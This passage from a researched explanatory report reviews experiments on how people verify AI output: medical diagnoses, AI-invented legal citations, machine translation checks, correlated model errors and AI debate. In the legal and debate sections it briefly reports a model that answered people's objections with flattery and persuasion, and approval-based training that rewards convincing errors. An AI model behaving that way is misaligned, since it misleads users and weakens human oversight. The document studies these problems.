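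The written explanation produced the largest gain from right answers and the largest loss from wrong ones. Both effects were about 50% larger than with a diagnosis alone. In terms of the acceptance model, the explanation made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, without making them much more selective.

People still gained overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the effects stayed the same, written explanations from an AI that was right less than about 61% of the time would make people less accurate than they were on their own. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that a wrong diagnosis hurt more than a right one helped, and that the team had simply managed to train very good models.

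Most of the improvement came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Half the pictures showed moles and half showed melanomas, so accuracy on melanomas can have risen by only about one point. The AI mainly reduced false alarms. That is useful, but average accuracy gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed cancer.

In one of the misleading cases, the AI had labeled an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma. The explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves, one of the warning signs in the guide. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included made-up features. More often they were based on signs that were ambiguous or only partly present, so a reader who checked the photograph could find something that seemed to confirm them.

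When the AI was right, lay people followed its written explanations more than the heat maps or similar photographs, especially when dermatologists rated the explanations as poor. When the AI was wrong, the written explanations weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

Someone who copied all 12 of the AI's diagnoses would have scored 83%, well above the average of 75.8%. But they would have made the same two mistakes as the AI, without any sign of which two diagnoses were wrong.

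### How well the doctors resisted

The 153 physicians had a much harder task because they saw photographs of various skin diseases and had to type in up to three possible diagnoses, without a short list of answers. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The physicians named the right disease first in 11.5% of cases on their own and in 33% with AI help. Wrong AI diagnoses barely lowered their accuracy in any of the four formats. Written explanations helped them least, although the difference from a bare diagnosis was not statistically significant.

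Physicians and lay people did different tasks, so it is hard to conclude that physicians resisted wrong advice better. Lay people started at about 70% accuracy, which left room for a large drop, while physicians started at 11.5% and could lose at most 11.5 percentage points on average, even if they followed every wrong suggestion.

Lay people also had only two options, "melanoma" and "mole", so those who rejected a wrong "melanoma" were left with the right answer, while a physician who rejected a wrong disease still had to find the right one among dozens. If a physician replaced their own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI, their score stayed the same even though the AI had influenced them.

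Because the tasks were not directly comparable, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they answered correctly only on cases where the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians. This is better evidence that experience helps, because both groups did the same task.

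But this measure partly reflects skill. Without looking at the AI, a physician who gets 11.5% of cases right would get two given cases both wrong 78% of the time. If those were the cases the AI got wrong, the physician would count as deferential. More skilled physicians would be labeled deferential less often, even if they attended to the AI as much as the students did.

The same problem affects the study's finding that the people who deferred most had been the least accurate to begin with. Among the public, deferential participants had scored 65.8% before seeing the AI's answers, compared with 72.5% for the others. People who struggle with a task may lean more on help, but some of this gap would appear even if nobody deferred to the AI. Someone who is right 60% of the time would miss both of the AI's wrong pictures unaided 16% of the time, compared with 4% for someone who is right 80% of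 the time.

The physicians' caution also made their first choice less accurate. They put the right disease first in 33% of cases, but would have done so in about 79% if they had copied the AI. They listed the right disease among their three possibilities about 60% of the time, up from 16% without AI, so many of them seem to have added the AI's answer below their own. That may be a sensible way to use advice that could be wrong, if the doctor goes on to order tests or refer the patient.

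### Testing an explanation or forming a view from it

Xu told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's explanation against their training. A non-expert may form their opinion from the AI's explanation, so one that is plausible but wrong can lead them to the wrong answer.

The misdiagnosed mole shows how this could work. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of melanomas are asymmetric and so are 70% of unusual moles. A physician who is considering an unusual mole as the alternative diagnosis knows that asymmetry fits both, so seeing it multiplies the odds of melanoma by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.1, which is almost no evidence. A lay person who has learned only that melanomas tend to be asymmetric might assume that 10% of moles are asymmetric. For them, the same observation multiplies the odds by eight. Both can see that the explanation describes the picture correctly,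 but the lay person overestimates how strongly this supports a diagnosis of melanoma.

This is an interpretation, because the experiment recorded people's answers and not their reasoning. If forming a diagnosis beforehand protects physicians, they should defer more when they see the AI's answer first. Xu and colleagues varied the order, and the share of deferential physicians was 19 points higher when a written explanation came first. This fits the interpretation, but the study divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of format and order, or about 19 in each, so the difference amounts to roughly four people. Among the public, the share was about eight points higher on average, which was not statistically significant.

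Final accuracy did not depend on the order in either group. The researchers recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which is reasonable advice, but these results support it only modestly. By contrast, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, cites research in which computer suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, and did little afterward. Both findings could be true if early advice has more influence, which helps when the advice is right and harms when it is wrong. The better order would then depend on how often the AI errs and how serious its errors are.

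### Radiologists and wrong diagnoses

Primary care physicians are not skin specialists, and people working in their own specialty might do better. Spitzer and colleagues' own trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, tested 101 radiologists in the United States with nearly 14 years of experience on average. Each diagnosed 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output, with its mistakes left in, as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

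When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list gave the same wrong diagnosis as its first choice 80% of the time. Radiologists still repeated the error 31% of the time with the single diagnosis and 30% with the step-by-step argument. These figures include radiologists who would have made the same mistake on their own, so they overstate how many changed their minds.

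Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about what might be missing. However, the comparison somewhat disadvantages the list format, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format. Its first choice was wrong for seven of the 20 patients in the list format, five in the single-diagnosis format and four in the step-by-step format. Some of the additional wrong diagnoses may have been more convincing. When the researchers looked only at patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that radiologists follow wrong advice than that one format prevents them from doing so.

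Across all 20 patients, the step-by-step argument raised accuracy by 12 points compared with working without AI. In the skin study, written explanations had helped physicians least. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-4V's explanations justified another model's diagnosis, while GPT-4 produced both the radiology diagnosis and the argument for it. A radiologist may be able to tell from a weak step in such an argument that the conclusion is wrong. The radiologists also knew more about scans than the primary care physicians did about skin.

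Even so, GPT-4 working alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists. With difficult scans, even a specialist may not know when to follow the AI and when to doubt it.

### Court cases that do not exist

An invented court case is far easier to detect than a wrong diagnosis. A lawyer can search a legal database for the case's name and citation and know within a few minutes whether it exists. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first prominent example, a federal judge in New York fined lawyers $5,000 after they relied on AI-invented cases in a brief, though a database search would have shown that none of those cases existed.

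The ruling itself briefly made the search less reliable. The judge attached one of the fakes, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, then added the text of the fake case and linked its citations, which led to other fakes. Within a few days they replaced the text with an image and added warnings.

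Courts have found many more since. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about AI-invented material. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data. By the company's count, 885 of the American entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

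These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many fakes went unnoticed. They may also reflect more lawyers using AI and judges and opposing lawyers looking harder for fakes. Charlotin told Scientific American in spring 2026 (*AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*) that the number of new decisions had levelled off at 350 to 400 a quarter. His database has since grown somewhat faster, from 1,398 entries in May to 2,184 in October, though some of the additions may be older decisions.

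One of the harshest penalties came in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark dispute. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), the defendant's lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. When the court demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation, and a later draft contained one more. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so the client lost because of its lawyer's conduct. In October she also awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the problem.

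If the lawyer had looked up ten of his 60 cases at random, he would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If only one of the 60 had been fake, the chance would have been 17%. A spot check can therefore expose a brief with many fake cases, but a lawyer who wants to remove every fake has to look up every case.

The lawyer said he had instead put the brief through three rounds of AI review. An AI reviewer that doesn't look up the cases may miss a fake one, as he did. Objecting to an answer doesn't always help either. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged a model's mistakes. The more they objected, the more its replies relied on persuasion, including flattery.

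Judges and arbitrators have also failed to catch invented cases. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia overturned a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin's database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

### Real cases with the wrong meaning

Not every false citation fails a search. Charlotin separates invented cases from false quotations and from real cases that a filing misdescribes.

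| Error | How to detect it | Who can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Search for the name and citation | Anyone with access to a legal database |
| Invented quotation from a real case | Search the decision for the quoted words | Anyone with the text of the decision |
| Real case with the wrong meaning | Read the decision and work out what the court decided | Usually someone with legal training |

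Suppose a tenant without a lawyer asks a chatbot for help, and it cites a real case for the rule that landlords must repair heating within 48 hours. The tenant looks up the case and finds a sentence about 48 hours, but it summarizes an argument the court went on to reject. The tenant has checked the source, as people advise, and is now more confident in a rule that doesn't exist. Even a correct description of the case may mislead the tenant if a later court has overturned the decision.

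Courts mostly report fabrications, which are easier to prove than misrepresentations. Among the 50 latest entries in a May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, 42 involved something invented and 15 something misrepresented, but only one involved misrepresentation alone. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) also puts fabricated citations first. A lawyer can defend a misdescribed case as a matter of interpretation, so misdescribed cases may be much more common than the database suggests.

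In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill AI describes, someone removed the fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. The court ruled that this did not correct the filing and called it a coverup. The edit also made the filing harder to check, because a judge could no longer search for the cases and discover that the statements had no basis.

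Many research tools for lawyers retrieve real documents before a language model writes an answer. This should make invented cases rarer, but the model can still misread what it retrieves. Magesh and colleagues tested leading products in 2024 (*Hallucination Free?*, 2025) and, according to UNC Law Library, found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. If errors occurred independently at those rates, a lawyer who relied on ten answers would have an 84% to 98% chance of getting at least one with a false or unsupported claim. Ordinary questions may be easier than those in the test, which would lower that chance.

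The products have changed since 2024, and recent court decisions show that the problem persists, but not how often it occurs. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product, and the federal appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies. Charlotin's entries for April 2026 include a filing with three invented cases that names Lexis+ Protégé as the tool. Vaquill AI found that 117 of the entries involving American lawyers named a tool. Roughly 30 to 40 of those named a product sold to lawyers and about 57 named ChatGPT, but these counts don't show which is safer because nobody knows how many lawyers use each one.

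### Being unable to check and failing to check

The chance of catching an error depends on how often a person checks and how often their checks succeed. A nurse who cannot read Somali may pass on an error in a Somali leaflet because she would miss it even if she studied the leaflet all day. A lawyer who doesn't look up a case may also pass on an error, though he would find it as soon as he looked. The table uses invented figures to show how two remedies would affect each situation, assuming everyone now checks 40% of the time.

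| Error and reader | Success rate when they check | Errors caught now | If they always checked | If an expert did their checks, with 98% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case, lawyer | 98% | 39% | 98% | 39% |
| Misdescribed case, lawyer | 60% | 24% | 60% | 39% |
| Misdescribed case, client | 10% | 4% | 10% | 39% |
| Somali mistranslation, nurse who reads no Somali | 2% | 1% | 2% | 39% |

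More checking would almost entirely solve the lawyer's problem with invented cases, and more legal knowledge would not help. The nurse needs someone who reads Somali, since more checking on her own is nearly useless. When a case is real but misdescribed, the lawyer needs both checking and knowledge, because even a lawyer who reads every decision will misread some of them. The threat of a fine could push someone to do a check they had skipped, but it would not enable the nurse to spot a mistranslation. If her hospital threatened to fine her for passing on mistranslations, she might stop handing out leaflets, including the correct ones.

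Some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed skipped checks to save time, and lawyers face the same temptation. At three minutes per citation, checking a brief with 60 citations takes three hours. Axios cites a March 2026 paper that found the main reason service workers didn't check AI output was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. Deadlines and shared work add to the problem. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute. The magistrate judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only the other two.

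Warnings help in some situations. Scientific American describes a Boston University experiment in which students used ChatGPT after reading that it tends to summarize academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The warning made them significantly more likely to check ChatGPT's summaries, but not its mathematics. Some said they already trusted it with mathematics, and others blamed the time limit. In a University of Pennsylvania experiment, cash rewards and feedback on each answer made people less likely to follow faulty AI advice, but some people still followed it.

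Penalties have not stopped lawyers from citing invented cases, even though lawyers have a duty to verify what they file. One lawyer told the Alabama Supreme Court that he would not cite invented cases again, then did so in the next sentence of the same filing. The number of court decisions does not show how many other lawyers the fines have deterred, because careful lawyers never appear in the database.

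Some people could check a citation but don't know that they need to. Someone representing themselves in court may never have heard that a chatbot can invent a case, or may not know where to look one up. They need only a short instruction and access to a database. A court could also run an automated search on every citation in each filing, which would catch invented cases even if nobody else checked. The search would not catch misdescribed cases, because those cases exist, and a client who looked them up would find that they were real.

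## Ways to check an output one cannot judge directly

A nurse who knows no Somali may still be able to check a Somali leaflet if software turns it into something she can judge, such as an English translation. Other aids give her a verdict (a score, a highlighted word or a written explanation), and she has to decide whether to believe it. Researchers have tested both kinds of aid on people who could not read the translation they were checking, and have also tested whether a second AI system can help someone judge the first.

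### Translating the translation back

Backtranslation checks a translation by translating it back into the source language. The nurse pastes the translated leaflet into the software, asks for English, and compares the result with her original. This takes a few seconds and doesn't require knowledge of the other language. But the second translation is also done by machine, so a difference between the two English texts may come from either translation, and the second may hide an error in the first.

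These three constructed examples use Spanish:

| Effect | English original | Spanish translation | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposes an error | Check that the nasogastric tube is in place | Compruebe que el tubo de ensayo esté en su lugar | Check that the test tube is in place |
| Hides an error | Take once a day | Tome once al día | Take once a day |
| Invents an error | Keep your wrist raised | Mantenga la muñeca en alto | Keep the doll up high |

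In the first example, the program chose the wrong Spanish words and then translated them correctly into English, so the nurse sees the test tube. In the second, it left the English word "once" in the Spanish sentence, where it means "eleven", and left it unchanged again when translating back. The English looks perfect, but the family reads an instruction to take eleven a day. The third Spanish sentence is correct, but *muñeca* means both "wrist" and "doll", and the program picked the wrong meaning when translating back.

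The nurse will probably guess that "doll" is a translation error, but she can't tell from the English whether it came from the original translation or the translation back. She therefore has to risk either withholding a correct leaflet or handing over a wrong one. The hidden error is more dangerous because the check has made her more confident in the leaflet.

Backtranslation should work well for catching omissions. If the translation leaves out the line about rescue medication, the English backtranslation will usually leave it out too, though the nurse still has to compare the backtranslation with the original line by line. Using a different program to translate back might also help, since a program that copies a word instead of translating it in one direction may well do the same in the other.

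In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) tested whether seeing a backtranslation helps people write text that translates well. They showed 52 English speakers screenshots of web forms, such as a hotel booking with a special request, and asked them to write the request in English for translation into Czech or Estonian. People could reword their English as often as they liked. When they saw a backtranslation, their confidence was 0.6 points higher on a five-point scale, but native speakers did not rate the translations significantly better.

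Rewording could improve a translation or make it worse. When one writer entered "I teach my son English", the Czech translation used the word for an Englishman, and adding "language" fixed it. Another writer changed "has expired" to "out of date", which made the Czech worse. The translations were rated 4.2 out of 5 on average, so there was little room for improvement and some of the extra confidence was probably deserved. But confidence was almost unrelated to quality, with a correlation of 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

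### Scores, highlighted words and tables of questions

Quality estimation software scores a translation without a correct version to compare it with. Developers train a model to predict the rating a person would give, using the source text and its translation. Because the model processes both texts, its score can reflect a mismatch that a nurse who reads only one of the languages cannot see. But she cannot check the score, and it may not reflect what matters to a patient. If "take one tablet" is translated as "take ten tablets", a model that predicts general quality may barely lower its score, because the wording differs so little.

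Some systems highlight suspect words, often in different colours for minor and critical errors. A highlighted Spanish word shows someone who knows no Spanish where a problem may be, but not what it is. A language model can add a written explanation, for example that the translation leaves out the dose, but the reader then depends on that explanation being right. In the skin-photograph experiment, written explanations increased both the benefit of right diagnoses and the damage from wrong ones.

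A question table divides the comparison into single facts. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, built theirs in these steps:

1. A language model lists the facts in the English source and writes questions about them.
2. The model answers the questions from the source.
3. Translation software turns the translation back into English.
4. The model answers the same questions from the backtranslation.
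5. The user sees both sets of answers side by side, in orange where they match and blue where they differ.

Suppose the source says that the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. The questions might be "What happened on 11 March 2020?" and "Who declared the pandemic?" If the translation names a different organization, the second pair of answers will differ. But if it changes March to May, both pairs may still match, because neither question asks for the date. Additions in the translation may also go unnoticed, because all the questions come from the source. The table also relies on a backtranslation, so it may not reveal the "eleven a day" error, which the nurse missed for the same reason.

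Backtranslation and question tables help someone who can read the original. A family with only the translation cannot use them in this form, as Ki and colleagues acknowledge.

### Scoring decisions and confidence together

The main experiments on these aids ask people whether they would pass on a translation and how confident they are, from 1 to 5. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, combined the two answers in a measure called confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA):

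CWA = (1 / *S*) × Σ (sign × *c* / 5).

*S* is the number of decisions, *c* is the confidence in each one, and the sign is +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one. The result lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose a nurse judges four leaflets. She is right about three, with confidence of 5, 4 and 2, and wrong about the fourth, with confidence of 5. Her score is (1 + 0.8 + 0.4 − 1) / 4, or 0.3. If her confidence in the wrong decision had been 1, she would have scored 0.5. Her accuracy is 75% in both cases, but in the second she had some idea which decision to doubt.

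The measure can reward boldness as well as good judgment. Someone who is right 60% of the time scores 0.12 on average if they always choose a confidence of 3, and 0.20 if they always choose 5. Anyone who is right more than half the time can therefore raise their score by always claiming full confidence. The measure also gives a trivial error the same weight as a deadly one.

### Physicians who could not read Chinese

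Mehandru and colleagues ran the experiment that later studies used as a model. They recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese and showed them 28 sentences from six real emergency department discharge instructions, with Chinese translations from Google Translate. The physicians decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. They first judged the translations without help. Then 30 physicians judged them again with a quality estimation label, and the other 35 did so with a backtranslation from Google Translate.

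Three bilingual physicians had judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate. They rated nine as posing at least a moderate clinical risk, including one that was life-threatening. The researchers turned the quality estimation scores into three labels, using cut-offs they had chosen with the help of 125 other sentences. The labels matched the bilingual physicians' judgments only roughly:

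| Label on the translation | Adequate | Inadequate | At least moderate clinical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the source | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Retains most of the meaning | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Preserves only some of the meaning | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Two of the nine harmful translations had the most reassuring label. A physician who withheld only translations with the lowest label would have given patients seven of the nine harmful ones.

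The labels still improved the physicians' decisions overall. Their average CWA, multiplied by 100, rose from 11.2 without help to 19.6 with the labels. With backtranslation, it hardly changed, rising from 7.9 to 8.6.

For harmful errors, however, physicians who saw a backtranslation did better than those who saw a label. For a sentence about antibiotic doses, 94% of the backtranslation group rightly held back the translation, compared with 53% of the label group. For a sentence telling patients that surgeons had drained their knee, the figures were 91% and 37%. Even with the life-threatening translation, about epilepsy medication, 20% of the label group and 3% of the backtranslation group failed to hold it back.

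A likely reason is that a backtranslation lets doctors use their medical knowledge. A physician who knows no Chinese can read a garbled drug instruction in English and judge how dangerous it would be. But the physician can't tell from a label such as "retains most of the meaning" whether the translation lost a polite phrase or a dose.

Some of the difference may also come from general caution. The backtranslation group did worse than the label group on the adequate translations, perhaps because translating them back made some of them look wrong. Neither aid worked on every sentence. Only 31% of the backtranslation group and 23% of the label group made the right decision about a warning to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin.

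Backtranslation caught more of the harmful errors than quality estimation, but the physicians said they would be less confident using it in clinical work, rating their confidence at an average of 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for quality estimation. Most of all, they wanted a simple indication of whether a translation was correct and an explanation of where the errors were.

### Four kinds of help with Spanish

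Ki and colleagues compared four aids in a study of 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish, and analysed the answers of 72. In the scenario, participants had to decide whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual person's review first. Everyone judged 20 translations, first without help and then with one of the aids. Five bilingual judges considered ten of the translations good enough to share and the other ten not good enough.

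| Aid | Right decisions before | Right decisions with aid | Changed from right to wrong | Good translations accepted | Bad translations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 59.3% | 64.7% | 10.0% | 75.3% | 45.4% |
| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 13.3% | 70.9% | 31.9% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 7.2% | 80.5% | 37.8% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 84.8% | 31.3% |

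All the aids except highlighted errors significantly improved decisions. People given the question table had the best final scores, but they had also started out best. They gained 10.6 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for people given a backtranslation, and the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly. With about 18 people per aid, the experiment was too small to show which of the two is better.

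Ki and colleagues define "over-reliance" as switching from a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the aid. Written explanations did worst by this measure, which concerns reliance on the aid rather than acting on a wrong translation. Explanations caused 48 such switches, and in 31 of them people rejected a good translation they had first accepted. Llama 3 wrote the explanations and was instructed to evaluate the translation's quality, which may have led it to find fault with acceptable wording. People with explanations ended up accepting about as few bad translations as those with the question table, but rejected almost twice as many good ones.

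Participants did not notice this drawback. They rated explanations 4.4 out of 5 for helpfulness, the same as backtranslations and question tables. Some liked being told exactly what was wrong. Highlights scored lowest, and one participant complained that they didn't show what the highlighted Spanish words meant.

People did better on good translations than on bad ones with every aid, although the gap was not significant for explanations. Even with the question table, they would have shared nearly a third of the bad translations. Nine of the ten bad translations contained errors the researchers classed as critical, such as changed or missing information.

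Backtranslation improved overall decisions here but not in the physicians' experiment, possibly because the errors came from different sources. The physicians saw mistakes that Google Translate had made, and Google Translate also translated the text back, so it could undo some of them. Ki and colleagues used human translations into which researchers had inserted errors. Google Translate had not made those errors, so it was more likely to reproduce them in English. This would also favour the question table, which relies on the same backtranslation. Both aids may therefore do less well on errors made by translation software.

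In both experiments, everyone judged each translation twice, so some of the improvement could come from simply judging it again. But the physicians with backtranslations also judged twice, and their overall score barely changed, which suggests this effect is small.

### When most translations are correct

Half of the translations in the Spanish experiment were bad, as were 13 of the 28 in the physicians' experiment. Researchers include so many bad translations because a test with one error in 50 sentences would need a very large number of judgments to measure how often people catch errors. Mehandru and colleagues deliberately picked sentences that were likely to cause trouble, and about a third of their translations posed at least a moderate risk. By contrast, an earlier study they cite found potentially harmful errors in 8% of Google Translate's Chinese sentences and 2% of its Spanish ones.

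This means that the overall accuracy figures don't carry over to ordinary use. In the Spanish experiment, someone who accepted every translation would have been right half the time. With software that is right 95% of the time, the same habit would be right 95% of the time, and better than any of the aids. The acceptance model instead uses the separate rates at which people accept good and bad translations. If those rates stayed the same for 1,000 translations, 50 of them bad, the results would be as follows:

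| Aid | Bad translations shared | Good translations held back | Share of shared translations that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Own judgment, no aid | 25 | 254 | 3.4% |
| Highlighted errors | 23 | 235 | 3.1% |
| Written explanation | 16 | 276 | 2.3% |
| Backtranslation | 19 | 185 | 2.4% |
| Question table | 16 | 144 | 1.9% |

With the question table, people would stop 34 bad translations and hold back 144 good ones, or about four good translations for every bad one. In the experiment, they held back about one good translation for every four or five bad ones. The aid works equally well in both cases, but when errors are rare, there are many more good translations that people can hold back by mistake.

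Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to the translations people hold back. If a bilingual colleague reviews them, she reads about 180 translations, which contain most of the errors, instead of 1,000. If nobody is available to review them, 144 families go without a correct leaflet, and 16 others still receive a bad one.

The table's figures for bad translations are probably too optimistic, because people may check less carefully when they rarely find an error. Highly motivated users might do better than these volunteers, though the volunteers did have some incentive, an extra $2 for getting more than 70% of their decisions right.

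### Asking another AI system

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask another chatbot. As Goldman's formula showed, the second answer adds little if the two systems tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they do, using hundreds of models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards that rank models by test score. On one, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

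Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A user who picks the two most accurate systems from different companies may therefore be choosing two that tend to make the same errors.

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions and would pick the same wrong answer on a third of those. About 0.4% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. Now suppose the same questions tend to be hard for both models, so both are wrong on 6% of questions and pick the same wrong answer on 60% of those. About 4% of the answers they agree on will be wrong, about ten times the rate with independent errors.

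Even so, agreement has reduced the error rate from 10% to 4%. Disagreement is more informative. In this example, the models disagree on about 10% of questions, and the first model is wrong on 62% of those. A user who cannot tell which model is right still knows which answers to take to an expert.

Models' errors can overlap more in specialized fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right 98.4% of the time, but someone who doesn't know the law can't tell which model that is. The comparison with the best model slightly understates the value of voting, since users seldom know in advance which model is best for their question. A vote may still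 be more accurate than a model chosen at random.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, so asking a second person would usually add more information than asking a second model.

Shared errors also affect a model that grades another model's work. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Judges also underestimated stronger models, because they marked down correct answers to questions they would have got wrong themselves.

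It can be hard to tell whether two translation systems agree. Two correct translations of a sentence may use different words, and a nurse who can't read either one won't know whether a difference matters. Comparing translations works better when they are in the reader's own language, and Carpuat and colleagues suggest that translation tools could show two versions automatically. Readers have good reason to ask for help with a passage where the versions contradict each other, but the comparison won't reveal a sentence that both versions omit.

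### Letting two AI systems argue

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers hoped that a judge who could not find a mistake alone would recognize it when an opponent pointed it out, and that a false claim would be harder to defend than a true one.

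The most encouraging results come from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024). Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story they had not read. AI debaters, each arguing for one of the answers, had the full story and could quote from it, and software marked the quotations that appeared in the text. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer in half the cases, and 88% with a debate. Language models acting as judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time in the same three conditions.

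The single adviser is a weak baseline because it defended a wrong answer half the time by design, which ordinary chatbots don't do. The human judges had also trained for the task, and the researchers kept only 21 of the 30 they recruited. But the size of the improvement suggests that people can get useful information from a dispute over a text they cannot see.

Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive by generating up to 16 drafts and choosing the one most likely to win the judge's approval. In tests with AI judges, this made debates more informative, because it helped the side with the right answer more than the other side, but it made the single adviser more misleading. Training models on the approval of people who cannot check their answers can therefore reward convincing errors.

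*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also supports the concern about a single adviser. When listeners had little initial confidence, language models persuaded them equally well of true and false claims. People who were already confident in the truth were harder to mislead, but most initial answers were not confident. Of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong.

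Debate doesn't always do better. In the story experiment, some of the benefit came from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that without such hidden information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate did beat a single adviser on contested factual claims, for both human and AI judges.

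*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people and no hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions on ten little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements before and after reading one debate. The share of right answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference.

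Right answers rose from 38 to 53 out of 92, but a coin toss would have got about 46 right. With so few answers, the final score could be close to chance. The researchers had also arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic, which left many wrong answers to correct. Someone who reads such a debate about their own medical treatment should not conclude that they can now tell who is right.

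Confidence after the debate was more useful. Among these participants and others who had read a debate before a group discussion, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about a quarter of answers were that confident. Combining answers also helped. When Carro and colleagues counted the votes of small groups and gave more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterward. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

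Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model gave mixed results. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. None of the three small open models improved significantly. A person who has another chatbot judge a debate may therefore get a worse answer than if that chatbot had never seen the debate.

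Experiments by Elasky and colleagues may explain some of these differences. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model criticized it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Criticism helped in three of the five combinations of models they tried. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to take the criticism on trust and repeat it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and all the judges were AI models rather than people.

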